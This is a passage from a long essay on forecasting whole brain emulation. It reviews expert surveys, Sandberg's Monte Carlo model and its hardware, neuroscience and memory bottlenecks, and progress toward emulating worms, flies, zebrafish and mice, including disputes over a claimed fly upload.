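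Some people may have ticked options carelessly. About 30 said that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, yet only seven said that the chance of it existing would never reach 50%. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". They included the list partly to make people think about what such a machine would involve before giving a date, and partly to learn whether people who favoured different approaches expected different dates. They found no relevant correlation.

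Emulation was selected by 46% of the AGI conference participants and 0% of the top-cited authors. By these figures, about 33 of the roughly 49 people who selected it came from the AGI conferences, and the share in the other two groups combined was about 23%.

Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but finding no supporters of emulation among 29 people is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 10% of top-cited authors had favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The 71 who didn't reply may also have had different views from those who did.

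Technical skill doesn't explain the gap either, since the vast majority of AGI participants did technical work. The setting is a more likely explanation. Müller and Bostrom hosted the AGI conferences at Oxford, where Bostrom's institute had published the emulation roadmap four years earlier. They also organised the 2011 philosophy conference, so two of the four groups knew who was asking. The invitation said Bostrom would use the answers in a book on superintelligence, which probably put off some sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased.

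Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this bias by pressing 28 people who hadn't responded, but only three then answered. Their answers didn't suggest that non-respondents expected AI later, but three people are far too few to settle that, and the comparison covered only forecast dates.

The sample's makeup is a bigger problem for comparing emulation with AI. Of the 170 respondents, 107 came from computer science and only three from biology, physiology or neuroscience, so as a group they knew a great deal about AI but had little professional knowledge of emulation.

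### The large surveys of AI researchers

In 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested interviewing AI researchers in more depth about which approaches would lead to human-level AI. The largest surveys since then have not included such interviews.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Neither the *2016 ESPAI questions printout* nor the questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains a question about emulation or about which approach will reach human level first. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes that year's questions as nearly identical, with some additions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, and none of its results concerns emulation. According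 to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran the survey again in 2024 and has kept almost all the questions the same to track changes in opinion.

The organisers knew about emulation. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2022. The organisers may have thought that machine learning researchers had little to say about brain scanning.

The surveys define high-level machine intelligence as "unaided machines" doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a cheap enough emulation might meet that definition. The dates they report are therefore forecasts for any route, even if most respondents were surely thinking of machine learning.

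The surveys came closest to asking about the route when they asked what drives AI progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if the previous decade had brought only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and better algorithms. In 2023 respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, although they considered all five inputs important. The list didn't include brain research, so respondents couldn't say whether it mattered.

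### Epoch AI's weights

Epoch AI reviewed published models of when transformative or human-level AI would arrive, using forecasts up to late 2022. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and Epoch scaled each person's scores to add up to 1.

Sandberg's model of emulation timelines, which has a median date of 2064, received an average weight of 0.03. One person gave it zero and nobody gave it more than 0.07. The highest weight, 0.50, went to "biological anchors", a model that uses brains and evolution only to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI, which wouldn't require copying a brain.

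Epoch's staff gave two reasons for the low weight: current AI progress had very little to do with brain emulation, and the model relied on projections of computing power that had not come true. The second reason fits the record of the roadmap's supercomputer trend.

A weight of 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% chance that emulation will come first. Someone might think Sandberg's model forecasts emulation very well and still give it a weight of zero here, because AI developers don't have to wait for emulation. Epoch AI suggests treating the model's forecast as something like a latest date for transformative AI if machine learning fails or advances very slowly. The weights are better evidence that by 2022 a group of specialist forecasters no longer considered emulation a useful guide to AI timelines. But they come from eight colleagues who had probably discussed the subject with one another.

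### Which digital mind comes first

The most recent of these surveys asks directly about order, but the competition is between conscious machines. In the questionnaire, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They told respondents to consider only systems that could be benefited or harmed roughly as much as a typical human, or more. Each respondent then divided 100% among the possible kinds of first digital mind. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports the results from early 2025:

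| First digital mind | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning system | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation, such as a whole brain emulation | 15% | 18.0% |
| Another type, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 10% | 12.2% |
| None will ever exist | 20% | 24.5% |

Excluding futures without digital minds, the mean estimates imply about a 23% chance that the first digital minds will be brain simulations and about a 61% chance that they will come from machine learning. The 23% figure is close to the quarter of respondents who chose emulation in 2011, although the questions were different.

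The 2025 figure is much too high to use as the chance that emulation arrives before human-level AI. Respondents were more confident that a brain simulation could be conscious in principle (a median of 88%) than that a machine learning system could (70%). Someone who doubted that a language model could ever feel anything might well choose emulation as the first digital mind while expecting AI to take over most jobs decades earlier. 89% of respondents thought it unlikely that any digital mind would arrive before AGI, so for nearly all of them an emulation could be the first conscious machine and still come after human-level AI.

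The experts' comments support this reading. Some wrote that emulations would come first only if attempts to create conscious machine learning systems stalled. Others expected AI to speed up emulation. Current investment influenced the answers more than intuitions about which machines could be conscious did.

The 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research or policy, and seven professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad recruited many of them through groups that study digital minds, and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important.

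### Who was right

It is slightly early to judge the experts' answers, because AI still can't do most human jobs. But the systems that have come closest are artificial neural networks trained on enormous datasets with fast hardware. The 2012 and 2013 survey listed neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware as separate options, and between 35% and 40% of respondents chose each one. More chose cognitive science and integrated cognitive architectures, neither of which contributed much to today's language models.

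The top-cited authors were right to leave out emulation. However, Müller and Bostrom found no other significant difference between the groups, so there is no sign that these authors were better than anyone else at recognising the approach that would work. They had less excuse than most, because they were invited in May 2013, several months after a deep neural network won the ImageNet contest. A sample of 29 could hide a moderate advantage, but clearly not all of them foresaw deep learning.

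The experts' zero for emulation may also partly reflect professional habit. People who have spent decades designing AI systems tend to expect human-level AI to come from that work, whether or not they know how quickly brain scanning is improving. Their expectation has held up well, but they could have formed it without looking into emulation at all, so it is weaker evidence than their reputations suggest.

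In the 2011 poll, 24 of 32 people correctly expected something other than an emulation to be ahead. The 12 who chose "completely artificial" were probably closest, although the origins of neural networks give some support to the 12 who chose "substantially inspired by biology". Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else, but with so few people in each group, they could have detected only a very large difference.

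AI researchers have been less reliable at predicting how fast AI would progress. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to their 2022 survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, while respondents in 2023 gave it an even chance by 2047. They caution that their respondents are experts in AI and have no known special skill at forecasting. If AI researchers have generally predicted dates that are too late, anyone who compared those dates with a forecast for emulation would have overestimated emulation's chance of coming first.

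## Which part of the technology arrives last, and whether emulation would come suddenly

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) calculates a date for emulation from separate guesses about computers, scanning and neuroscience, and records which of the three arrives last. A forecast that gives only a date can leave this out. Like any Monte Carlo model, Sandberg's picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and works out the result. It repeats this 100,000 times to see how often each result comes up.

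If powerful enough computers arrive last, people will probably see emulated animals years before the first emulated human. If the neuroscience arrives last, computers will already be cheap, and a single discovery could lead to thousands of emulations almost at once.

### How the model works

Each run makes six random draws:

1. The level of detail an emulation needs, centred on roughly level 5 of the roadmap's scale, with a spread of about one level. This sets the computing power for one emulation running in real time.
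2. A computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Budgets of $1–10 million are as likely as budgets of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. A curve for future computing power per dollar. The program takes a random sample of historical data and fits an S-shaped curve to it, which rises quickly and then levels off. Hardware arrives in the year when the budget buys enough computing power.
4. The year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at any time in the 30 years after the paper.
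5. The time scanning then takes to succeed, which averages about 10 years with a standard deviation of 10.
6. The time neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. They start in the same year as the scanning work, but the standard deviation is 30 years.

Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The table shows one invented run.

| Quantity | Invented draw | Result |
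|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Level 5 | One emulation needs 10²² FLOPS |
| Budget | $100 million | Each dollar must buy 10¹⁴ FLOPS |
| Computing curve | Reaches that price in 2056 | Hardware ready in 2056 |
| Start of research | 2028 | – |
| Scanning | 14 years | Scanning ready in 2042 |
| Neuroscience | 21 years | Neuroscience ready in 2049 |

In this run emulation arrives in 2056, and hardware is last. The project spends its whole budget on a single emulation.

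If neuroscience instead takes 47 years, it will be ready in 2075. If computing prices keep falling tenfold every 6.4 years after 2056, the $100 million computer will cost about $100,000 by then. A project with $100 million could then run a thousand emulations on the day the first one works. Sandberg measures this "overshoot" by how many emulations $1 million can run when emulation arrives, which is 0.01 in the first version of the run and about 10 in the second.

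Sandberg considers the neuroscience date the hardest to estimate. Forecasters usually look at how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects are similar until researchers understand the problem much better. The model assumes that the problem has a solution. It also sets no limit on the cost of scanning, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates at $4 billion for a human brain, four times the model's largest computer budget.

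### Three versions of the result

The paper's main version uses computing data from Koh and Magee, while earlier versions used a data set by the economist William Nordhaus. An appendix replaces the S-shaped curve with an exponential one that never levels off. The dates and the figures for how often each part arrives last cover only the runs in which emulation eventually succeeds.

| | Main version | Nordhaus data | Exponential curve |
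|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of successes by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| 50% by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| 75% by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Not given |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Not given |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Not given |
| Runs where computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% | None in principle |

Within each version, the middle half of the dates spans 27 or 28 years, but the versions' medians differ by up to 56 years. The choice of computing curve therefore affects the forecast date more than the random draws do.

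Leaving out the failed runs makes the dates look earlier. If the main version included them, the chance of emulation would reach 50% in the early 2070s instead of 2064. With the Nordhaus data, it would never reach 50%, because 51% of the runs fail.

Leaving out the failed runs also makes the two data sets seem to disagree about hardware more than they do. Those runs failed because of inadequate computers, so it is reasonable to count them as limited by hardware too. Hardware's share then rises to about 65% in the main version and 67% on the Nordhaus data. Neuroscience comes last more often in the Nordhaus figures mainly because they exclude so many runs with inadequate computers.

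### Hanson's objection

Hanson liked an earlier version of the model but thought its S-shaped curve was implausible. In that version, computing costs get close to a permanent floor by about 2040 and the maximum budget never grows, so an emulation that is still too expensive when costs level off stays too expensive. Hanson found it very hard to believe that growing a new mind in a womb would always be cheaper than computing one, since biology seems far from the best possible design. He added that a maximum budget that never grew would mean economic growth had stopped.

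The comparison with biology is the weaker argument. An emulation has to calculate what proteins and membranes in a brain do on their own, so it could stay more expensive than a brain even if other computing became extremely cheap. Hanson's point about budgets looks stronger now than it did in 2014, because technology companies spend so much on data centres that a limit of $1 billion for an emulation computer looks low. However, nobody has offered emulation projects anything close to that much.

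In a later version of the paper, Sandberg accepted that assuming a minimum cost was pessimistic, because a rich enough civilisation might afford vast amounts of computing. That version added the exponential curve, which has no minimum cost. Under this curve, computers always become good enough eventually, but the median moves from 2064 to 2115 because a single exponential follows the slower average of the whole record, while the S-shaped curves reflect the rapid improvement after 2000.

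A steeper exponential would make the date even earlier. Sandberg was wary of fitting one to recent data alone, because a forecaster can get nearly any growth rate by choosing where "recent" begins.

### Why it matters what comes last

If hardware is the last part to arrive, emulating small brains will become affordable before emulating large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many years earlier the computer needed to emulate each animal's brain would become affordable than the one needed for a human brain, assuming that the computing needed depends on the number of synapses. On their trend for commodity computers, the gap is 19 years for a mouse, about 10 for a cat and about 5 for a macaque. On their supercomputer trend, the gaps are 11, 6 and 3 years. Anyone following the field would know roughly when to expect a human emulation from these earlier emulations.

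The first human emulations would also be rare. In Sandberg's hardware-limited runs, they cost between $1 million and $1 billion each. He thinks emulations would begin to compete with human workers at around $1 million each, so they would have little economic effect until prices fell.

If neuroscience arrives last, the computers needed to emulate all these animals may already exist, and one discovery could make several of the emulations possible at once. Sandberg warns that this could happen after a long period without visible progress, when most people no longer think the field is worth watching. Cheap computing would then allow many emulations, or fewer emulations running much faster than people. If scanning arrives last, there may be many copies of only a few people, because few brains would have been scanned.

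Overshoot is below 1,000 in the most typical of these runs, but it reaches several billion or even 10¹⁶ in the extreme ones. The largest values occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg doesn't know how seriously to take them.

The model's results probably don't deserve much weight, because some of the computing curves behind them are physically absurd. In the main version, the 90% range for 2100 goes up to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per dollar, or 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second for one dollar. The paper cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram of matter, so a one-dollar computer that fast would have to weigh at least 300 kilograms.

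### From computers to data

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the most likely limits on large simulations. They also thought that processing and interpreting scans was a bigger bottleneck than the supply of data. In the main model from 2014, hardware was still the last technology to arrive in most successful runs.

By 2024 the emphasis was changing. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) wrote that computers were nearly able to simulate a brain of human size, and asked whether its size or its complexity would be the bigger challenge. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues named experimental data as the main barrier. Most of that data falls under neuroscience in the 2014 model, because researchers need it to work out how neurons behave.

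Different rates of progress explain much of the change. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Computing power per dollar grows more than 35-fold per decade on the roadmap's commodity trend.

By Schons's figures, recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times the 20 million or so that the best optical methods manage. If recording capacity grew fivefold per decade, closing that gap would take about 40 years. For a human brain, the gap is 860,000-fold and would take about 85 years to close, even if researchers could use the same methods on people.

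If Schons's plan to predict neurons' behaviour from their structure works, an emulation project might not need to record every neuron, but the plan also requires a lot of new data. The Allen Institute likewise says that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do.

Today's main barrier won't necessarily be the last one overcome. Insect models already run on ordinary hardware, so data is what limits them. For human emulation, which part arrives last depends on the level of detail. If the trend in commodity computers continues, a project with $1 billion could afford the processing power for level 4 now, for level 5 around 2050 and for level 6 around 2070. Without superhuman AI, researchers seem unlikely to finish the necessary neuroscience before the last third of the century. Neuroscience would then arrive last at levels 4 and 5, but at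 level 6 the hardware could easily take as long.

Recent simulations support this view. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on about four-fifths of the LineShine supercomputer. They estimated the wiring from MRI scans. They kept the synapses fixed, leaving out learning, because biologists don't know enough about it to set the parameters for a whole brain. They also describe the scarcity of detailed recordings as a key challenge.

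Researchers simulating the mouse cortex have the same problem. A 2025 simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had 9 million fairly detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to GeekWire's report on it, biological realism would require "much more experimental data production and model building work".

### Memory could still delay hardware

The 2014 model considers only processing power. In a footnote, Sandberg says enough storage will very likely be available many years earlier. The roadmap's tables supported that assumption, but it looks doubtful now.

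Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak processing power of computer hardware has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write data, has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips has grown 1.4-fold. Over ten years, processing power grows about 240-fold, memory bandwidth 10-fold and connection speed 5-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator, from the early 2000s, but only 540 times the memory.

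Feng and colleagues' program for simulating a brain model sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used. The processors have to wait for data from memory, and they also exchange tiny messages. These average 357 bytes, while network links usually need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed.

Feng and colleagues save memory with a method that a real emulation probably couldn't use. Their model assigns connections at random within limits taken from brain scans, so the program doesn't have to store every synapse. It can repeat the same random calculation whenever a neuron fires and get the same connections again. In a test covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. But no random formula will reproduce the wiring of a particular brain, and the program can't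 regenerate a synapse that has changed through learning unless it stores the change.

Hardware for a working emulation may therefore arrive later than we would expect from processing speeds. Slow memory matters less for a brief demonstration, though it would still need storage for a map of the brain's wiring.

### How sudden it could be

The table shows the estimated overshoot if neuroscience arrives last, in 2075. It starts from the upper end of today's computing costs, about $1 billion for a level 4 emulation and $10 trillion for level 5. In the first column, costs fall at the commodity rate. In the second, they fall only as fast as memory bandwidth has grown, a crude allowance for the memory problem.

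| Level needed | Emulations per $1 million in 2075, if costs fall tenfold every 6.4 years | If costs fall tenfold every 9.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | About 45,000 | About 100 |
| Level 5 | 4 or 5 | 0.01 |

Neither trend is certain to last another half-century, and a slowdown would reduce every number. Large overshoot requires either a fairly simple brain or several more decades of rapidly falling costs. A breakthrough in neuroscience today would produce almost no overshoot. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide would run about 750 emulations, even if AI companies gave up all their chips.

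A breakthrough today wouldn't quickly produce a human emulation, because nobody has scanned a human brain in enough detail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a one-year scan would need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak, as well as the 16,000 microscopes. A project of that size would be hard to hide, and the microscope orders would probably attract attention well before the scan began.

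There would be much less warning before emulation arrived if somebody had already scanned a human brain and stored the images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human connectome would take up between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression, plus backups. Large data centres could store a connectome across much of that range. Once neuroscientists learned how to interpret the images, the remaining work would be mostly software. But this order of events seems unlikely, because a sponsor has little reason to pay billions for a scan before knowing which molecules it must record.

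The shift in the expected bottleneck from computers to data makes a sudden arrival less likely than the model's neuroscience-limited runs suggest. Those runs fit a case where researchers lack one crucial insight. If they mainly lack measurements, they will have to collect them over many years, and small brains will still come first because they are easier to record and scan. Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* uses trends in supercomputers, brain mapping and recording to estimate that a cell-level simulation of a mouse brain could be feasible around 2034 and a marmoset's around 2044, with a human's probably later. These simulations might not qualify as emulations, but on this schedule a mouse simulation would give at least a decade's warning of a human one.

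Superhuman AI could shorten that sequence to a year or two. Overshoot would then matter less to the economy, because AI would already be doing the work.

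## What progress on worms, flies, fish and mice says about timing

If human emulation is getting closer, emulations of smaller animals should arrive first. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to work up from a worm to an invertebrate that can learn, then a small mammal, a large mammal and finally a human. They also proposed a test in which researchers would train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the emulation still behaved as the animal had learned to. An emulation with fixed synapses could pass because it would only have to keep an old memory, so a harder test is whether the emulation can learn something new.

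By late 2026 nobody had a convincing emulation even of the worm, so nobody could run either test. Some of the many smaller advances matter much more than others for forecasting when human emulation will arrive. A finished wiring map shows that imaging and tracing are getting cheaper. A model that correctly predicted what unrecorded neurons do would matter more, because it would help with a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

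### The worm

Researchers first mapped the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, in 1986. They have made about ten more maps since.

Models of the worm have improved slowly. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk by a researcher trying to simulate the worm, a group at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm in 2004 that reacted to pokes on the head but did little else. The group knew which neurons were connected but not their electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a much more detailed body. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the muscles, but no sensory signals travel back from the body to the neurons.

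BAAIWorm, from 2024, does have that feedback. Its neurons drive 96 virtual muscles, the movement changes what the worm senses, and those sensations affect the neurons. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But it includes only 136 neurons, fewer than half of a real worm's, and it doesn't learn. Its developers checked five neurons against electrical recordings. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms, rather than measuring the strength of each synapse.

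Nobody has the recordings to do much better. One of the larger data sets covers about 60 worms for 16 minutes each, with roughly 150 neurons measured 1.7 times a second. Schons also says that the most anyone has recorded is about half of a worm's neurons, or less than a third when the worm can move freely.

### Why people disagree about the worm

Schons says critics of brain emulation often bring up the worm. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, and any laptop can run 300 simulated neurons, so the critics conclude that the obstacle is something more basic than size. Some supporters also made predictions that now look too optimistic. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on a worm project at MIT, wrote of being "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but abandoned the project a year after writing this.

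Supporters reply that the early projects started before the necessary tools existed. According to the Asterisk essay, researchers used to measure neurons' electrical properties by attaching an electrode to each one, and could measure about three at once. Microscopes fast enough to watch a whole worm brain, and sensors bright enough to make its neurons visible, came into use around 2013 to 2015, when the early projects were already stalling.

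The worm is also hard to track as it crawls, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. A young zebrafish has hundreds of times as many neurons but is easier to work with, because it can lie still in a gel and breathe through its skin.

The critics are right that a wiring map isn't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, which makes it harder to build one model from many animals.

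But the shortage of data is real, and it might be fairly easy to fix. In 2024 a team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds of activity. The error shrank steadily as the team added data. From this trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes each, that is 2,240 hours, or about three months for one microscope running day and night. Predicting two minutes of activity is far from emulating a worm, but researchers can't have tried very hard if they haven't collected this much data.

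Neglect helps explain why the science has been slow, but it is a weaker defense of the forecasts. Schons's dates for humans assume that sponsors will spend tens of billions of dollars, yet nobody has founded even one well-funded institute to emulate the cheapest animal.

A successful worm emulation might not help much with emulating humans, because most worm neurons seem to signal through gradual changes in voltage, while mammalian neurons mainly fire pulses. The record on worms is a reason to forecast human emulation somewhat later, mainly because it shows how little a wiring map reveals about a working brain, but it isn't good evidence that emulation is impossible.

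### The fly

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that wiring can still reveal a lot. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a map of an adult fly's brain. All the neurons followed the same simple rule. The researchers used software to infer from images of the brain whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron.

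Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as happens in a real fly. The model also reproduced part of the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. These results from such a crude model are encouraging for anyone who hopes that level 4 on the roadmap's scale will be enough for emulation.

Feeding and grooming are fairly fixed responses, though, and Schons says the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. The model has no hunger and cannot learn, so it is not yet the learning invertebrate that Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind.

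### The claim that a company had uploaded a fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. Flickering dots beside it formed the shape of a fly's brain. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team, which included Shiu, connected the 2024 brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had published. When the body touched sugar or collected virtual dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons. It ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these. Controllers already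 trained to imitate a fly's movements then produced the walking and grooming.

The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, such as how sharply the fly turns when a particular neuron fires. Eon called the visual system's activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

The most detailed criticism came from supporters of brain emulation. The nonprofit Carboncopies Foundation argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model was hiding the brain model's failures, because a controller that can already walk will turn almost any signal into a convincing step, even the output of a random number generator. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that a three-line program could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Eon's system didn't simulate any of the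 nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into leg movements.

Researchers at the University of Washington then built a deliberately absurd version. In *The digital sphinx*, they attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained a network connecting the two until the fly walked. They suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's. One peer reviewer asked them to test this, and others noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have contributed something. Even if they did, a lifelike walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is accurate.

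Eon is much more careful in its written account than Andregg was in his post, and says the work doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg later defended the claim by saying there are different levels of uploading. By that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024.

The demonstration is useful engineering, but it should barely change anyone's forecast for human brain emulation. Nearly all its parts existed by early 2025, and it didn't involve learning or memory. Carboncopies Foundation proposes better tests, such as whether the virtual fly's neurons track its direction as a real fly's do, and whether it has the memories of an individual fly. The second test is close to the roadmap's test with a trained animal.

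In September, Januszewski and Jain announced a more important result, the finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 125 million connections. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* describes another map that covers both. Modellers can now try to replace the ready-made walking controller with the fly's own circuits.

So far the public has mostly used the male fly's map for fun, connecting it to games such as Doom and Minecraft. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these projects and found that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, admitted that it had learned only one track and couldn't play others.

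### The zebrafish

Young zebrafish are probably the most informative animals to watch over the next few years. They are vertebrates, their neurons fire pulses as ours do, and they are transparent enough for researchers to observe activity in most of the brain with a microscope.

*Improving brain models with ZAPBench* (Lückmann and Januszewski, 2025) introduced a test of how well models can predict activity across a whole fish brain. The test uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons, measured 7,879 times, or about once every 0.9 seconds. That is too slow to catch individual pulses, since some neurons in a young fish's cerebellum fire about nine times a second.

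When ZAPBench came out, nobody had mapped the fish's wiring. One model in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) had to learn a correction for the whole brain in place of a wiring map.

Janelia, an American research campus, has made a draft map of that kind with Harvard and Google. Called *Fish Fire&Wire*, it combines the wiring of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old fish with recordings of the same animal's brain activity. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the team can match activity to wiring for more than half of the neurons. During the recordings, the fish swam towards light, reacted to flashes and gave up when its swimming stopped having any effect.

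The newly mapped fish is probably the ZAPBench fish, because the same three institutions recorded that one and planned to map it. However, Google Research's *Open datasets* still describes the mapping of the ZAPBench fish as in progress. If the two are the same animal, the recording covers only about half of the neurons in the new map. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage for fish at about 80%, but they assumed a brain of around 100,000 neurons.

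The map isn't finished. Janelia expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years in total, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Laboratories can request the current draft, but they must agree not to submit papers based on it before 1 December 2027. Published results are therefore unlikely before 2028.

Those results should matter a great deal for human brain emulation, because Schons's plan for large brains depends on predicting what neurons do from their structure. The fish data offer the first chance to try this across an entire vertebrate brain. Researchers could train a model on some of the fish's neurons and see whether it predicts the others. Success would remove one of the biggest doubts about his schedule, but failure would be harder to interpret because the recordings are slow, there is only one fish, and electron microscope images leave out most of the chemistry.

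Another data set, Fish1, could help with the chemistry. It labels the molecular type of 40,000 neurons in a seven-day-old zebrafish, although it isn't a complete wiring map.

Researchers have also made some progress on learning. In a study published in September 2026, they mapped part of the hindbrain of an elephantnose fish and used the map to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensations. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one circuit, but it shows that a static map can help explain how synapses change.

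### The mouse

Work on mice is at a much earlier stage. Researchers have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is slightly fewer neurons than in a fly's brain but roughly ten times as many synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of the cells.

The US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to prove its methods on pieces of about 10 cubic millimetres by 2028 and to map a whole mouse brain by around 2033. The teams would have to go from those pieces to a brain about 50 times as large in five years. That is ambitious but not absurd, since Schons thinks newer methods could map the whole brain in about five years.

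Meeting the 2033 target would suggest that a human map could be made more cheaply. It would be much weaker evidence of when anyone could run an emulation, because a map of a mouse's wiring leaves out the same information as a map of a worm's.

### What gets harder with size

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. A human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse, and so about 600,000 times as many as a fly.

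The worm's complete wiring map was finished in 1986, and the fly brain's, with about 470 times as many neurons, in 2024. At that rate of growth, a mouse map would be finished around 2062 and a human map around 2106. Recent progress has been faster. The largest finished map grew from 25,000 neurons in 2020 to 166,000 in 2026, doubling about every 2.2 years. If that continues, a mouse map would be finished around 2045 and a human map in the late 2060s. Each trend is based on only two maps, and a mouse neuron takes far more work to trace than a fly's. Better software could easily speed up progress further, and the 2033 target depends on that.

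Larger brains take more imaging, tracing, storage and computing. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, uncompressed images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, and those of a human brain more than 2,000 times as much. Handling this increase is mostly a matter of money and automation. The methods for slicing and imaging tissue work well across species, so a team that can map a mouse brain cheaply will already have much of what it needs to map a human one.

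Money helps less with recording living brains, because light can't reach all of a brain much larger than a fly's or a young fish's. Recording methods also transfer badly between species, because researchers may lack the genetic tools to make an animal's neurons glow, or the animal may not tolerate being held still.

Other problems might need solving only once. If researchers learn from fish which details a model can leave out, or how to predict a synapse's behaviour from its molecules, they won't have to rediscover it for each of 86 billion human neurons. They would still have to check that the rules hold in mammals, and collect human data where they don't. But the number of cell types doesn't grow in proportion to the number of neurons, and a fly's brain already has thousands of types.

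An accurate emulation of a fish or fly should change forecasts of human brain emulation far more than the animal's tiny brain suggests. Much of the remaining work would become a problem of scale, which engineers have a good record of solving. A map of a mouse brain, without a working model of any animal, would leave open the hardest scientific question, which is how to turn a map into a working model.

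### Milestones to watch

The effects in this table apply to a human emulation built without superhuman AI. The milestones would give less warning if neuroscience were the last part to be ready.

| Milestone | State in late 2026 | Effect on a human date |
|---|---|---|
| A model uses a fish's wiring to predict the activity of neurons it wasn't trained on | Draft data available, no papers before December 2027 | Much earlier if it works, somewhat later if it fails |
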